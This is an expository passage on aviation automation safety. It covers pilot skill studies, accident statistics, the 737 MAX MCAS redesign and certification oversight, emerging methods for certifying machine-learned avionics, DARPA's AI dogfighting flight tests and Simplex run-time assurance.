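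The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group made 29 findings in its *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). It found weaknesses in manual flying, especially in recovering from stalls and taking over from the autopilot. Pilots sometimes relied too heavily on automation and were reluctant to intervene, and they continued to make errors in selecting modes and programming the flight computer. The group also credited automated systems with contributing significantly to aviation's safety record, and pilots with regularly containing risks before they led to accidents. Because the study did not follow the same pilots over time, it could identify common problems but could not measure how much skill pilots had lost.

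In a 2014 experiment, Stephen Casner of NASA and his colleagues tested the skills of 16 airline pilots by having them fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument.

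Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about during the flights, and the results suggested that these mental skills last better in pilots who stay engaged while the automation flies. Because the study had only 16 pilots and no record of their earlier ability, it is better evidence of which skills are weak than of how quickly they fade. Its findings imply that an hour of hand-flying with the map and flight director switched on may exercise the skills that need practice least.

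### Accident rates by generation

Despite these accidents, fleet statistics suggest that automation has made flying safer. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides Western-built jets into four generations and averages their accident rates over ten years. A hull loss is an accident that destroys the aircraft or leaves it too damaged to be worth repairing.

| Generation | Typical equipment | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights |
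|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2, from 1964 | Better autopilots and autothrottles | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3, from 1980 | Electronic displays and flight management systems | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4, from 1988 | Fly-by-wire with envelope protection | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The figures for the two newer generations run to 2025. Those for the older two are the last values before their traffic fell below a million flights a year, so the top and bottom rows also come from different eras. Over the decades, airlines adopted crew resource management, regulation became stricter and training improved. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

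Comparing generations 3 and 4 in the same decade removes some of this problem, and generation 4 still has about a third of generation 3's fatal accident rate. The strongest evidence for a particular technology concerns loss of control in flight, which envelope protection should help prevent. Over the full record, generation 4's rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents is 91% lower than generation 3's. Envelope protection probably accounts for a good part of that difference, but the two groups also differ in age and may differ in their operators and routes. Age affects the hull-loss figures directly, because an older aircraft is worth less and so takes less damage to write off.

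Crashes into terrain show why "automation" is too broad an explanation. Over the past 20 years, the rate of fatal crashes of this kind fell by 94%, while the share of flights with both a flight management system and a modern terrain warning system rose from 68% to 99%. In Wiener and Curry's terms, flight management systems are automatic control and terrain warning systems are automatic monitoring. Because the two spread together, the statistics can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

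The rates also depend on how Airbus classifies aircraft and which accidents it counts. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in generation 3, so the two MCAS crashes count against the generation without fly-by-wire. Air France 447 is no longer in the ten-year average for generation 4. Airbus also leaves out the Boeing 787 that crashed in India in June 2025, killing 260 people, because the cause is not yet classified. With 21 million generation 4 flights in 2025, a ten-year rate of 0.04 per million implies fewer than ten fatal accidents, so leaving one out changes the rate noticeably. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of generation 4 flights that year. These problems probably don't reverse the overall trend, but they make the exact ratio between generations less certain than it appears in the table.

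### Changes to the aircraft and to training

The FAA let the 737 MAX return to service in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Its changes dealt with each weakness in the original design:

| | Original MCAS | Revised MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Used one | Compares both and shuts down for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Could restart after every pilot correction | Acts once each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
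| Authority | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, without a safe overall limit | Never more than the pilot can overcome with the column |
| Sensor-disagreement alert | Did not work on most of the fleet | Works on every aircraft |
| Training | Computer-based course without MCAS | Simulator session that includes MCAS |

Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Shutting MCAS down when its sensors disagree is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An essential function would need a third source, preferably one that works differently, because the three airspeed probes on Air France 447 failed together. European regulators pressed for an independent check on the MAX's angle-of-attack readings, and Boeing agreed to develop one that estimates the angle from other data.

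After Air France 447, European regulators ordered airlines to replace the type of probe involved. The BEA asked for training in manual flying and stalls at high altitude. It also asked for exercises that surprise the crew, because pilots who know the scenario in advance do not experience the shock of a real failure. From 2019, American airlines had to train pilots in full stalls and upset recovery in simulators. Stall training also changed to prioritize lowering the nose over adding thrust.

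The BEA's request that regulators consider requiring an angle-of-attack display had less effect. Boeing later sold the display as an option on the 737 MAX, and because of a software error, the alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors worked only on aircraft with the display.

### Who checks the manufacturer

The FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) system lets a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on the agency's behalf. This creates a conflict of interest, because they work for the company but are supposed to represent the regulator. On the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated nearly nine-tenths. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists this conflict among five main factors in the House findings, along with production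 pressure, faulty assumptions, concealment and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

Boeing had a financial reason to play down MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record a concern that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training.

The main defence of delegation is that regulators cannot employ enough specialists to do everything themselves. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that ending it would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. An official review committee also judged the system sound in 2020. But delegation works only if the regulator knows what it has delegated, and FAA staff did not fully understand how powerful MCAS had become.

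In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each company employee who acts on its behalf and forbids companies to interfere with those employees. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command. The provision that most directly addresses the weakness behind the four-second assumption bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical system until it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave.

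By 2026 the reforms were only partly in place. In 2024 the FAA adopted a rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, but gave them until 2027 to comply. The 2020 law also set a deadline of December 2022 for new designs to have modern crew-alerting systems. Congress later exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX, but required them to have the extra angle-of-attack check and a way to silence a false stick shaker. Airlines must add both to existing MAX aircraft within three years of the largest version's certification.

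The FAA still delegates certification work. An expert panel set up under the law reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference with its ODA staff less likely but still left managers opportunities to retaliate against them. The FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025. That September, it let the company resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

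## Certifying machine learning, 2018 to 2026

After the two 737 MAX crashes, investigators could read the rule that MCAS followed and explain what was wrong with it, but a neural network has no such written rule. In 2018 EASA set up a task force on AI, partly to work out what developers should show instead. Most of what regulators and industry have produced since is non-binding guidance or still in draft.

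### From requirement to code

SAE International and the European standards body EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning systems. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, explains that existing standards do not fit because the training algorithm produces the detailed design, so people cannot trace that design to the function's requirements as they can with conventional source code.

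*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at Airbus Helicopters that uses a network to estimate a helicopter's weight during take-off. No on-board sensor measures this weight, so operators use a deliberately pessimistic sum of empty weight, fuel, people and cargo. The network receives 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power. The engineers had no formula connecting these measurements to the weight, so they could not specify the right answer for a given set of inputs. Instead, they set a limit on the average error over many take-offs, which a tester can check.

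Structural coverage is as uninformative here as it was for Pai's sign detector. The estimator's learned numbers are stored in a data file, separate from the code. If someone replaced that file with random numbers, the same tests would run almost the same code, and coverage would be about the same.

EASA calls the evidence that has to fill this gap "learning assurance". The term means planned work to show that the data and training have produced a model that works as intended, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

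### The W-shaped process

EASA worked out the steps of learning assurance with Daedalean, a Zurich company that develops camera-based aids for pilots. Their two joint studies, from 2019 to 2021, used a landing-guidance system and a traffic detector as examples. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, running down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The new process looks like a W because it has two of these cycles. Engineers train and test the model on development computers, then move it to the aircraft's hardware and test it again.

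For a camera that looks for other aircraft, the steps might go like this:

1. Engineers write the system requirements and define the operational design domain (ODD), for example daylight, a minimum visibility and certain types of aircraft.
2. They turn these into data requirements, then collect and label images. If the ODD includes gliders over snow, the data must include them too. They divide the images into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
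3. Before training, they choose how to measure performance, which kinds of network to try and how to pick the best one.
4. They train the candidates and compare them on the validation images.
5. They run the chosen model on the test images, estimate how well it will do on new ones, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, which may store numbers less precisely.
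7. They check the converted model's speed, memory use and accuracy on that computer.
8. A separate check confirms that the team used the data properly and that the data matched the requirements. Conventional testing of the whole system follows.

The test images are useful as evidence only if engineers did not use them to train or choose the model. The second study corrected a misleading passage about this in the first. The later study allows engineers to try several models on the test set, but only under careful control.

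Converting the model can also change its behaviour. Computers round numbers, so the order in which a processor adds them can alter the result. In *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025), Valot, Fabre and colleagues propose limiting the error that conversion can add. Suppose the requirement allows an average error of 3% and the trained model achieves 2%. If the converted model never differs from the original by more than one percentage point on the test data, it still meets the requirement, and engineers don't have to repeat every earlier test.

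The helicopter team set a stricter rule, that the outputs must match those of the training software to the last bit. They tried nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format, and eight passed. The ninth failed because it used an instruction that multiplies and adds in one step, which rounded the result differently.

### What 38,000 test samples can prove

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to estimate how often a model will be wrong in service. Let *p* be the model's true error rate and *p̂* the share of *n* independent test samples that it gets wrong. The chance that *p̂* and *p* differ by ε or more is at most

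2e^(−2nε²)

To have 99.9% confidence that the test result is within 0.01 of the true rate, set this expression to 0.001 and ε to 0.01:

n = ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 38,005

If a model gets 2% of 38,005 test images wrong, we can say with 99.9% confidence that its true error rate is between 1% and 3%.

This test works for a network of any size, but the samples must represent the conditions in which the aircraft will fly. The samples must also be independent. Successive video frames are not, because they show nearly the same scene. The engineers must also fix the model before the test. If they tried 100 models on the same test set and kept the best, they would need about 61,000 samples for the same guarantee.

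An error rate of 1% is very high by aviation standards. With a camera taking ten images a second, the model would get 360 of 36,000 images wrong every hour. The required number of samples also grows in proportion to 1/ε², so setting ε to 10⁻⁹ would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ samples.

A test with no errors supports a stronger claim, by the same arithmetic as for conventional software. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) gives the rule that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, after *n* correct answers and no errors. So 38,005 correct answers would show an error rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per image, and three billion correct answers would support a rate below about 10⁻⁹ per image. At 36,000 images an hour, the lower rate would still allow a wrong answer about once every 28,000 hours, far more often than the hourly limit for a catastrophic failure allows.

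Tracking software can prevent an error in one image from causing a failure by combining several images and ignoring an object that appears in only one. It helps much less if the network fails to recognise a particular glider against a particular cloud, because the mistake may last for the whole encounter. Engineers therefore need to count independent encounters, which are much harder to collect than images.

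### Monitors and guards

Testing cannot show that failure rates are this low, so the rest of the system has to limit the damage when the model is wrong. One safeguard is to check whether the model is working within its ODD. The helicopter design marks an estimate as invalid if the measurements break set rules, such as a maximum speed. A separate out-of-distribution monitor checks for data unlike the training data, such as a speed and an engine power that are each normal but never occurred together in training.

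Neither monitor can be relied on to catch a wrong answer to an ordinary-looking input, so a system needs something that checks the answer. Tan cites Bloomfield and Rushby, who argue that a system's architecture should compensate for any component that engineers can only weakly assure. They suggest a strongly assured guard that checks the component while it runs, or a second component of a different design.

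Suppose a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and its guard misses one in 100,000 of those failures. Together they would fail about once in a billion hours. But the guard has to achieve that miss rate on the cases where the model fails, which may be hard for the guard too. To show this by testing, engineers would need about 300,000 examples of the model's failures, with the guard catching every one. A practical guard would therefore have to be simple enough to verify another way, such as by mathematical proof.

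Checking a neural network's output is easier for some functions than for others. A simple program can check whether a commanded bank angle is safe, but it cannot confirm that the network has missed nothing in an image. Transponder signals could confirm some of a camera's detections, but the camera is most useful for finding aircraft that send no signal.

### EASA's levels and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work with people. EASA (2026) summarised the levels in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities:

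| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Helps to gather information, analyse it or make a decision | Makes the decision |
| 2 | Makes decisions or acts automatically, in cooperation with a person | Oversees it |
| 3 | Carries out operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

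The safety assessment, rather than these levels, still determines how dangerous a system is. A Level 1 system that gives a pilot bad advice near the ground could do more harm than a Level 3 system with a minor function. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS malfunction within four seconds would not have met that standard.

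The main guidance is EASA's Concept Paper. Issue 02, published in March 2024, sets objectives for Level 1 and Level 2 machine learning, covering learning assurance, explainability, human factors and safety risk. The paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it when agreeing the conditions for a particular certification project. According to the paper, aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, the approach used in the Pilot's Associate.

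On 10 November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, as a step towards formal rules. EASA says the notice's detailed specifications respond to the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. The Act amends the law governing EASA's work, so aviation rules have to take it into account. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven AI, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that in September the agency was still moving towards requirements for specific domains.

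Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft shows developers what EASA is considering, but it can still change. For that reason, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) kept the 2024 version as the main reference for its design.

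### The FAA's roadmap and the shared standard

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It is a plan of work, without detailed objectives like those in EASA's Concept Paper. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It wants to start with lower-risk uses, learn from them and rely on industry standards where it can. It also warns against treating AI as a person, since people and organisations remain responsible for safety. EASA is more willing to describe AI as a team member, and its framework includes an ethics assessment.

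Work on certification methods continues in the United States. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates current ways of verifying and validating learned systems. It describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

The joint committee's standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983, should give companies on both sides of the Atlantic a common method for certifying machine learning. It treats a model and the data processing around it as one "ML constituent". Existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft. Under the 2025 draft, engineers must assess the hazards first, and can use the standard only if the result calls for assurance level C or lower, which limits it to major and minor failure conditions.

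The draft covers only supervised learning with models that do not change in service. It excludes human factors and information security, which the committee plans to address in separate reports. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, yet it allows some errors if performance meets a threshold. These positions are compatible only if "correct" means that errors stay within agreed limits, so choosing those limits becomes a central safety decision.

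The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as under development, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December. The supporting information and worked use cases are targeted for June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to work without them.

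### PilotEye

PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American avionics company Avidyne, is the project that has gone furthest towards certification. It uses cameras and neural networks to warn pilots of light aircraft about traffic, including birds, drones and gliders that send no signal, and the pilot decides how to respond. Hughes describes a test version with one to four cameras and a computing box, and classes it as Level 1.

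According to Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, the approval needed to modify an existing aircraft design. EASA is reviewing the project at the same time. The planned date has slipped repeatedly:

| Source | Expected certification |
|---|---|
| Daedalean's early plan | 2023 |
| Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* | Early 2025 |
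| AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) | End of 2025 |

Daedalean's early plan also included a level B system, due in 2024, that could control an aircraft directly in an emergency landing. PilotEye is aimed at level C. By June 2025 the regulators had completed two of four audits of its development. The third was due to start that summer, according to *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. In August 2025 the drone manufacturer Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean.

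Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told the journalist Scerri that the company checks its model on a separate data set and then locks the model. Locking makes the output repeatable but not necessarily correct, since a locked model that misses a glider in one image will miss it every time it receives that image. Detection also gets worse in poor visibility, and the company has been working on adding infrared cameras.

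The audits are better evidence than a demonstration, because regulators examine how the developers worked as well as what the system can do. But no published audit results let an outsider judge how often PilotEye misses traffic or raises false alarms. Daedalean's related helicopter system has reportedly flown for more than 1,200 hours. Even if it had never failed, the flights alone would support only the claim that it fails less than about once in 400 hours. The limit for a level C function is usually one failure in 100,000 hours.

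AOPA reported in autumn 2025 that no authority had certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation, evidently using "AI" to mean machine learning. As of October 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have announced such a certificate for PilotEye or any other machine-learned function.

### Runway signs and helicopter weight

Konstantin Dmitriev and colleagues studied a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. They first argued that it could meet level D under existing standards. In 2023 they described a level C version with two networks of different designs, so that one could compensate for the other's mistakes. The work is a research case study, and the system is not an approved product.

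The sign reader depends on its two networks making different mistakes. Networks trained on similar images may fail on the same signs, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same inputs. Tan cites a study that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, even those from different companies. Language models are very different from a sign reader, so this result only suggests that the sign reader's networks might have the same problem. Developers would need to measure how often both networks fail on the same image.

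The public evidence for the helicopter weight estimator is more detailed. The developers assumed level C rather than deriving it from a full safety assessment. They required the average error to stay below 3% of the maximum take-off weight, and the network achieved 1.9% on the test data. They also wanted 99% confidence that the average error in service would be within 5% of the test result. They calculated that this required more than 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110. They needed far fewer than 38,000 because their formula uses the measured spread of the errors, while Hoeffding's inequality assumes the worst possible spread.

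The team also used a formal method to prove that numbers inside the network would stay within the ranges the computer could store. To make the proof possible, they replaced some of the network's usual mathematical functions with simple limits. The proof guards against numerical overflow, but not against a plausible estimate that is wrong.

Some estimates could also be off by much more than the reported average error, which would be 190 kilograms for a ten-tonne helicopter. If a terrain warning system relied on the weight estimate, a large underestimate could make the helicopter seem able to climb better than it can. The requirement would then need to limit large errors as well as the average.

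The design has other gaps. Its out-of-distribution monitor uses unsupervised learning (training without labelled answers), which ED-324 does not yet cover. The developers measured the network's speed but did not calculate its worst-case running time. They present the work as a good starting point for certification, which seems fair.

### The safety net

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tried to avoid statistical evidence altogether. They worked with simplified, open-source versions of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. Like the compromise that Damour and colleagues suggested in 2021, their design, called a safety net, combines neural networks with part of the original lookup table:

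1. Engineers train networks to reproduce the advice in the table.
2. They run the networks on every entry and compare the answers.
3. They save the correct advice for each entry that the networks get wrong in a small backup table.
4. In flight, the computer checks the backup table first and uses a network only if it finds no entry there.

The check covered about 2.2 million entries for the system that advises turns and 36.5 million for the one that advises climbs and descents. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and the backup table supplied the rest. Together, the networks and backup table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

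The engineers do not need Hoeffding's inequality here because they have checked every case in the table instead of a sample. They can even train and test on the same data, since the network only has to memorise a finite list. Overfitting, when a model learns its training examples too closely to do well on new ones, is normally a serious fault but is harmless here.

However, the guarantee applies only to the listed points, and a real encounter will usually fall between them, where the network could give different advice. Earlier safety nets used formal proof to cover whole regions between the points, but for a smaller set of encounters. The simplified turning system fixes both aircraft's speeds at about 118 knots, and the full ACAS X specifications cover up to 10,000 times as many states. The safety net also repeats any mistake in the original table.

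Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong advisory could be catastrophic. The function would therefore probably need a level above C, which the first issue of ED-324 does not cover. Their work supports one claim in a safety case for such a system, that compression has not changed the table's advice, but it does not make the whole collision avoidance system ready for approval.

### Adapt the process or replace it

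The standards committee wants to keep the existing process and add only what machine learning needs. This is practical because engineers and regulators already know how to assess hazards, control changes and test software, and a frozen network runs like any other software. The runway-sign and helicopter projects suggest that developers can fit a learned model into this process at level C. But no authority has yet accepted the complete evidence for such a model, and the committee has itself been cautious in stopping at level C.

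Others think the mismatch is deeper. Aviation development goes through planned stages, each with documents to approve, while developers of learned models repeatedly collect data, train, test and return to an earlier step. Christensen and colleagues favour a version of the W-shaped process that also feeds experience from operation back into development. They also cite researchers who argue that higher levels need assurance methods made for AI, and a review that found no single method sufficient at every level.

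A development loop would help engineers find rare conditions that their first data set missed, but each new model it produced would need fresh evidence. The helicopter team reduces this work by keeping the learned numbers separate from the code, so that retraining does not change the program. The new numbers still need testing because they determine the program's answers.

An FAA-sponsored initiative took a different approach, the Overarching Properties. A developer would show three things about the finished product instead of following a prescribed process: its specification describes the behaviour people want, the product meets that specification, and anything extra in it is harmless. This would allow more kinds of evidence for a learned model. It would also require more judgement from regulators, who could rely less on a familiar list of objectives.

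None of these approaches removes the need for evidence about rare errors. Whichever process developers follow, a test of a few thousand samples cannot support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The safety net avoids this problem by checking the network against a complete table of answers, but no such table exists for everything a camera might see, so a high-criticality camera system would need another way to catch the network's mistakes. At level C, where the consequences are less severe, adapting the existing process looks reasonable, and PilotEye's remaining audits would test it better than another case study would.

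## Machine-learned pilots in flight tests, 2019 to 2026

The US Air Force has let learned systems fly a fighter, although no civil authority appears to have certified one even to advise a pilot. The Air Force could do this because the fighter was a test aircraft with two pilots on board who could take over. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program DARPA began in 2019 to build pilots' trust in automated air combat. DARPA chose dogfighting, close-range combat between aircraft within sight of each other, as the test problem.

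### How a network learned to dogfight

DARPA began with a simulated competition for eight teams, which ended in August 2020. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the contest.

Both finalists used reinforcement learning, which needs no labelled examples of good flying. A neural network receives the state of the fight and moves the controls, and the simulator returns a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to increase its reward in later fights.

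Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how Lockheed Martin trained the runner-up. Fifty times a second, the agent (the trained program) received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and set the throttle and control surfaces. It scored damage whenever the opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead of its nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was

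(3,000 − d) / 2,500

so a shot from 500 feet did twice as much damage as one from 1,750. An aircraft also lost if it went below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck".

An untrained network would almost never get an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it would have little reward to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards for progress, such as closing in from behind, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three networks with different rewards. One tried to stay behind the opponent, and the other two concentrated on shooting, one more aggressively than the other. A fourth network chose between them ten times a second. The team started training against easy scripted opponents and added harder ones, including earlier versions of the agent, once the agent was winning more than half its fights.

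A penalty discourages a behaviour but does not rule it out. In 100 test fights against one opponent, an early version of the agent lost five by flying below the hard deck. The version that entered the final never flew below it in 300 fights, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

The team also found that identical networks gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were only about a millionth, but because each command changed the next input, they sometimes grew enough to turn a win into a loss. The Lockheed team responded by cutting off the extra decimal places. The developers of the helicopter weight estimator had rejected one of their processor set-ups over a similar rounding difference.

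### The 5–0 result

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final. On 20 August 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL, Heron's agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0. He had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course and flew with a virtual-reality headset. Lockheed's agent also beat a graduate of that course 5–0.

Five wins in five fights would show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent wins more than about 55% of fights against that pilot in that simulator. The agent also had several advantages:

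- **Perfect information.** It received the opponent's exact position and movement without sensor noise, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. APL designed the pilot's display to give him matching information, but he had to find it and interpret it during the fight.
- **Fast, precise control.** It could adjust every control 50 times a second.
- **Head-on gun attacks.** It won mainly with accurate shots as the aircraft flew towards each other. GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute that entered one of the other agents, says fighter pilots do not typically use this manoeuvre.
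- **Fewer rules.** Defense News reports that the simulator agents had not yet learned to follow combat training rules or the limits that protect the aircraft and its pilot.
- **Practice.** It had trained for this simulated contest, while GTRI points out that fighter pilots don't usually train in virtual reality.

The pilot was in no danger, but he had learned his habits in real aircraft, where a head-on pass at gun range can end in a collision. In the fifth fight he survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the agent's plane of attack, though he still lost. He may have been learning to counter the agent, but one longer fight is too little evidence to tell.

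The trials showed that reinforcement learning could fly very effectively when the rules and the aircraft model were fixed. DARPA (2020) planned to test next how well it would work in a real aircraft, which the trials could not show, and how much pilots would trust it.

### The X-62A flights

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the aircraft's first flights under AI control, in December 2022. Agents from four organisations, including APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron, flew it against simulated opponents, using simulated weapons. DARPA skipped a planned earlier stage with small drones. Lt. Col. Ryan Hefron, the programme manager, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

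The Air Force and DARPA flew more tests in April 2023. For two weeks that September, the AI fought an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A made 21 test flights in the whole period. According to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the teams made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. They sometimes revised the software within a day, or uploaded a new version while the aircraft was flying. People prepared these new versions, unlike on NASA's F-15, where the software learned in flight. DO-178C would still require developers to verify each change before anyone relied on it.

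The agents now had to follow the rules they could ignore in the simulator. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team wrote safety algorithms for the AI. It also cites a DARPA video saying that the AI never violated human norms for safe flight. The article does not explain whether the rules were penalties during training or limits outside the network. The difference matters because Lockheed's hard-deck results show that a network trained with penalties may still break a rule.

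In September the AI first flew defensively, then made nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, as seems likely, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision, which would have given the safety pilots less time to react than the four seconds Boeing assumed for an MCAS failure. Kohler says the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but even 21 flights without a takeover would show with 95% confidence only that the takeover rate was below about 13% per flight.

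Officials said the agents performed well but withheld the number of wins and losses, citing "national security". Hefron said the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely, and the flights support that. But outsiders can't tell how well the agents fought a real F-16. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The agents presumably received the other aircraft's position over a data link, so they may have kept some of the advantage they had in the simulator.

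Col. James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told reporters in 2024 that there was no path to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. The draft civil standard would not provide one either, because it covers only supervised learning and only up to level C.

### The Simplex architecture

Run-time assurance could make such an aircraft easier to certify, because safety would no longer depend on proving that the network is always right. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a common form called the Simplex architecture. It has four elements:

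- A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally flies the aircraft.
- A monitor watches the aircraft's state and the controller's commands.
- A switching condition defines when the monitor must intervene.
- A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, takes over and keeps the aircraft safe.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a version in which the monitor predicts the state the next command would put the aircraft in. If that state is safe, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

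An aircraft can be above its minimum altitude but diving too fast to stay above it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule now, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules. The monitor must keep the aircraft in the safe set.

Engineers can then replace the complex controller without re-verifying the monitor and backup, which suits a programme that changes its software overnight. Auto GCAS works much the same way, with a human pilot as the complex controller. Hobbs and colleagues caution that developers still need some confidence in the complex controller.

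### An altitude floor

Suppose an AI-flown fighter must stay above 5,000 feet and is descending at 400 feet per second. The backup takes one second to begin its recovery, then slows the descent by 64 feet per second every second, about 2 g. With a descent rate *v*, a delay *t* and an upward acceleration *a*, the aircraft will lose

v × t + v² / 2a = 400 × 1 + 400² / (2 × 64) = 400 + 1,250 = 1,650 feet.

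The monitor checks ten times a second, and the aircraft falls 40 feet between checks. At 6,700 feet, the monitor predicts that the aircraft will be at 6,660 feet by the next check, 1,660 feet above the floor, so the AI keeps control. At 6,660 feet, waiting for the next check would leave only 1,620 feet, so the monitor switches to the backup at once. The aircraft levels off at 5,010 feet.

The result depends on the monitor's measurements and assumptions, as well as on the backup:

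| What is wrong | Lowest altitude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,010 feet |
| Sensor: the altimeter reads 300 feet too high | 4,710 feet |
| Model: the aircraft is heavier than assumed and can manage only 48 feet per second every second | About 4,590 feet |
| Backup: engineers verified it only for upright flight, and an inverted aircraft needs three seconds to begin the recovery | 4,210 feet |

In each failed case, the monitor's code could match its specification, as the MCAS code apparently did. If the monitor intervened 500 feet higher, that would fix the sensor and model cases but not the backup case. It would also interrupt the AI more often when nothing was wrong.

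Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can give its complex controller only as much freedom as the backup controller's certified safe region allows. Working with mobile robots, they propose switching between several backups to enlarge that region.

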